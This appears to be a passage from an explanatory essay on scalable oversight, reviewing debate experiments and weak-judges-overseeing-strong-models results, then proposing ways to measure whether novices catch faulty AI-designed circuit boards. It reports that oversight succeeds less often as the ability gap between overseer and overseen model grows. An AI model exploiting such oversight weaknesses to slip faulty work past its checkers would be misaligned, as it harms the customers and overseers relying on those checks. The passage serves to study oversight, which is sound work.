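Another experiment found a smaller benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm opinions. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time reduced it by 1.3%.

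That adviser is a weak baseline, because an ordinary AI system is meant to give the right answer every time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that compared oversight methods with a stronger baseline, consulting a strong model that was free to give its own view. The oversight methods gave no overall advantage. If a model is right 95% of the time, a novice who always follows its advice will be too, and a method that encourages the novice to overrule it can easily lower that accuracy. To improve on 95%, oversight would have to help people recognise the wrong answers.

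Checking may become harder as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the results, debate succeeded more often than the other games at a given difference in ability. But oversight succeeded less often in all of the games as that difference grew.

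Debate may work better for circuit design than for these general questions. If one AI objects that the reset pin is wired to ground and another defends the wiring, the gardener can ask both for the relevant datasheet page, and then has to judge one sentence instead of the electronics. Debate would help much less if a part were missing and neither AI mentioned it, or if the two gave plausible but different estimates of a radio range that nobody had measured.

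### What would show the gap shrinking in engineering?

Higher scores on EEBench or the Remote Labor Index would show that AI produces better work, but not that novices accept fewer bad designs. Even if a count showed that they were accepting fewer, it would not explain why.

| | Faulty designs | Share of them that novices catch | Faulty designs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 30% | 140 |
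| Better designs | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| Better checking | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Better designs with subtler faults | 50 | 10% | 45 |

The last three rows are all large improvements for customers, with similar numbers of bad boards. But only better checking helps novices recognise more of what is wrong. In the last row they are worse at it, which would be a problem if they moved on to a product where a 4.5% failure rate was dangerous.

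Researchers could separate these cases by measuring, for each generation of models, how many of the boards that novices order are faulty and how well novices can tell sound designs from faulty ones with whatever AI help is available. A useful method of checking designs should beat simply following the best model's recommendation. The orders should include a fixed set of requests, to measure progress, and a fresh set of what people currently ask for, to show whether harder tasks have cancelled out that progress.

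Detecting an improvement gets more expensive as designs get better, because it takes more boards. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5% takes over 400 boards from each generation, and a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. Companies that sell AI designs could measure error rates more cheaply from returned products and repair records if they followed up on the boards their customers had built.

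Guarantees would also be good evidence, because a company that misjudges its failure rate loses money. A refund for a dead greenhouse sensor wouldn't prove much. It would be much more persuasive if a company promised to pay for any fire started by an AI-designed battery charger, at about the price an insurer asks to cover a charger designed by a human engineer.
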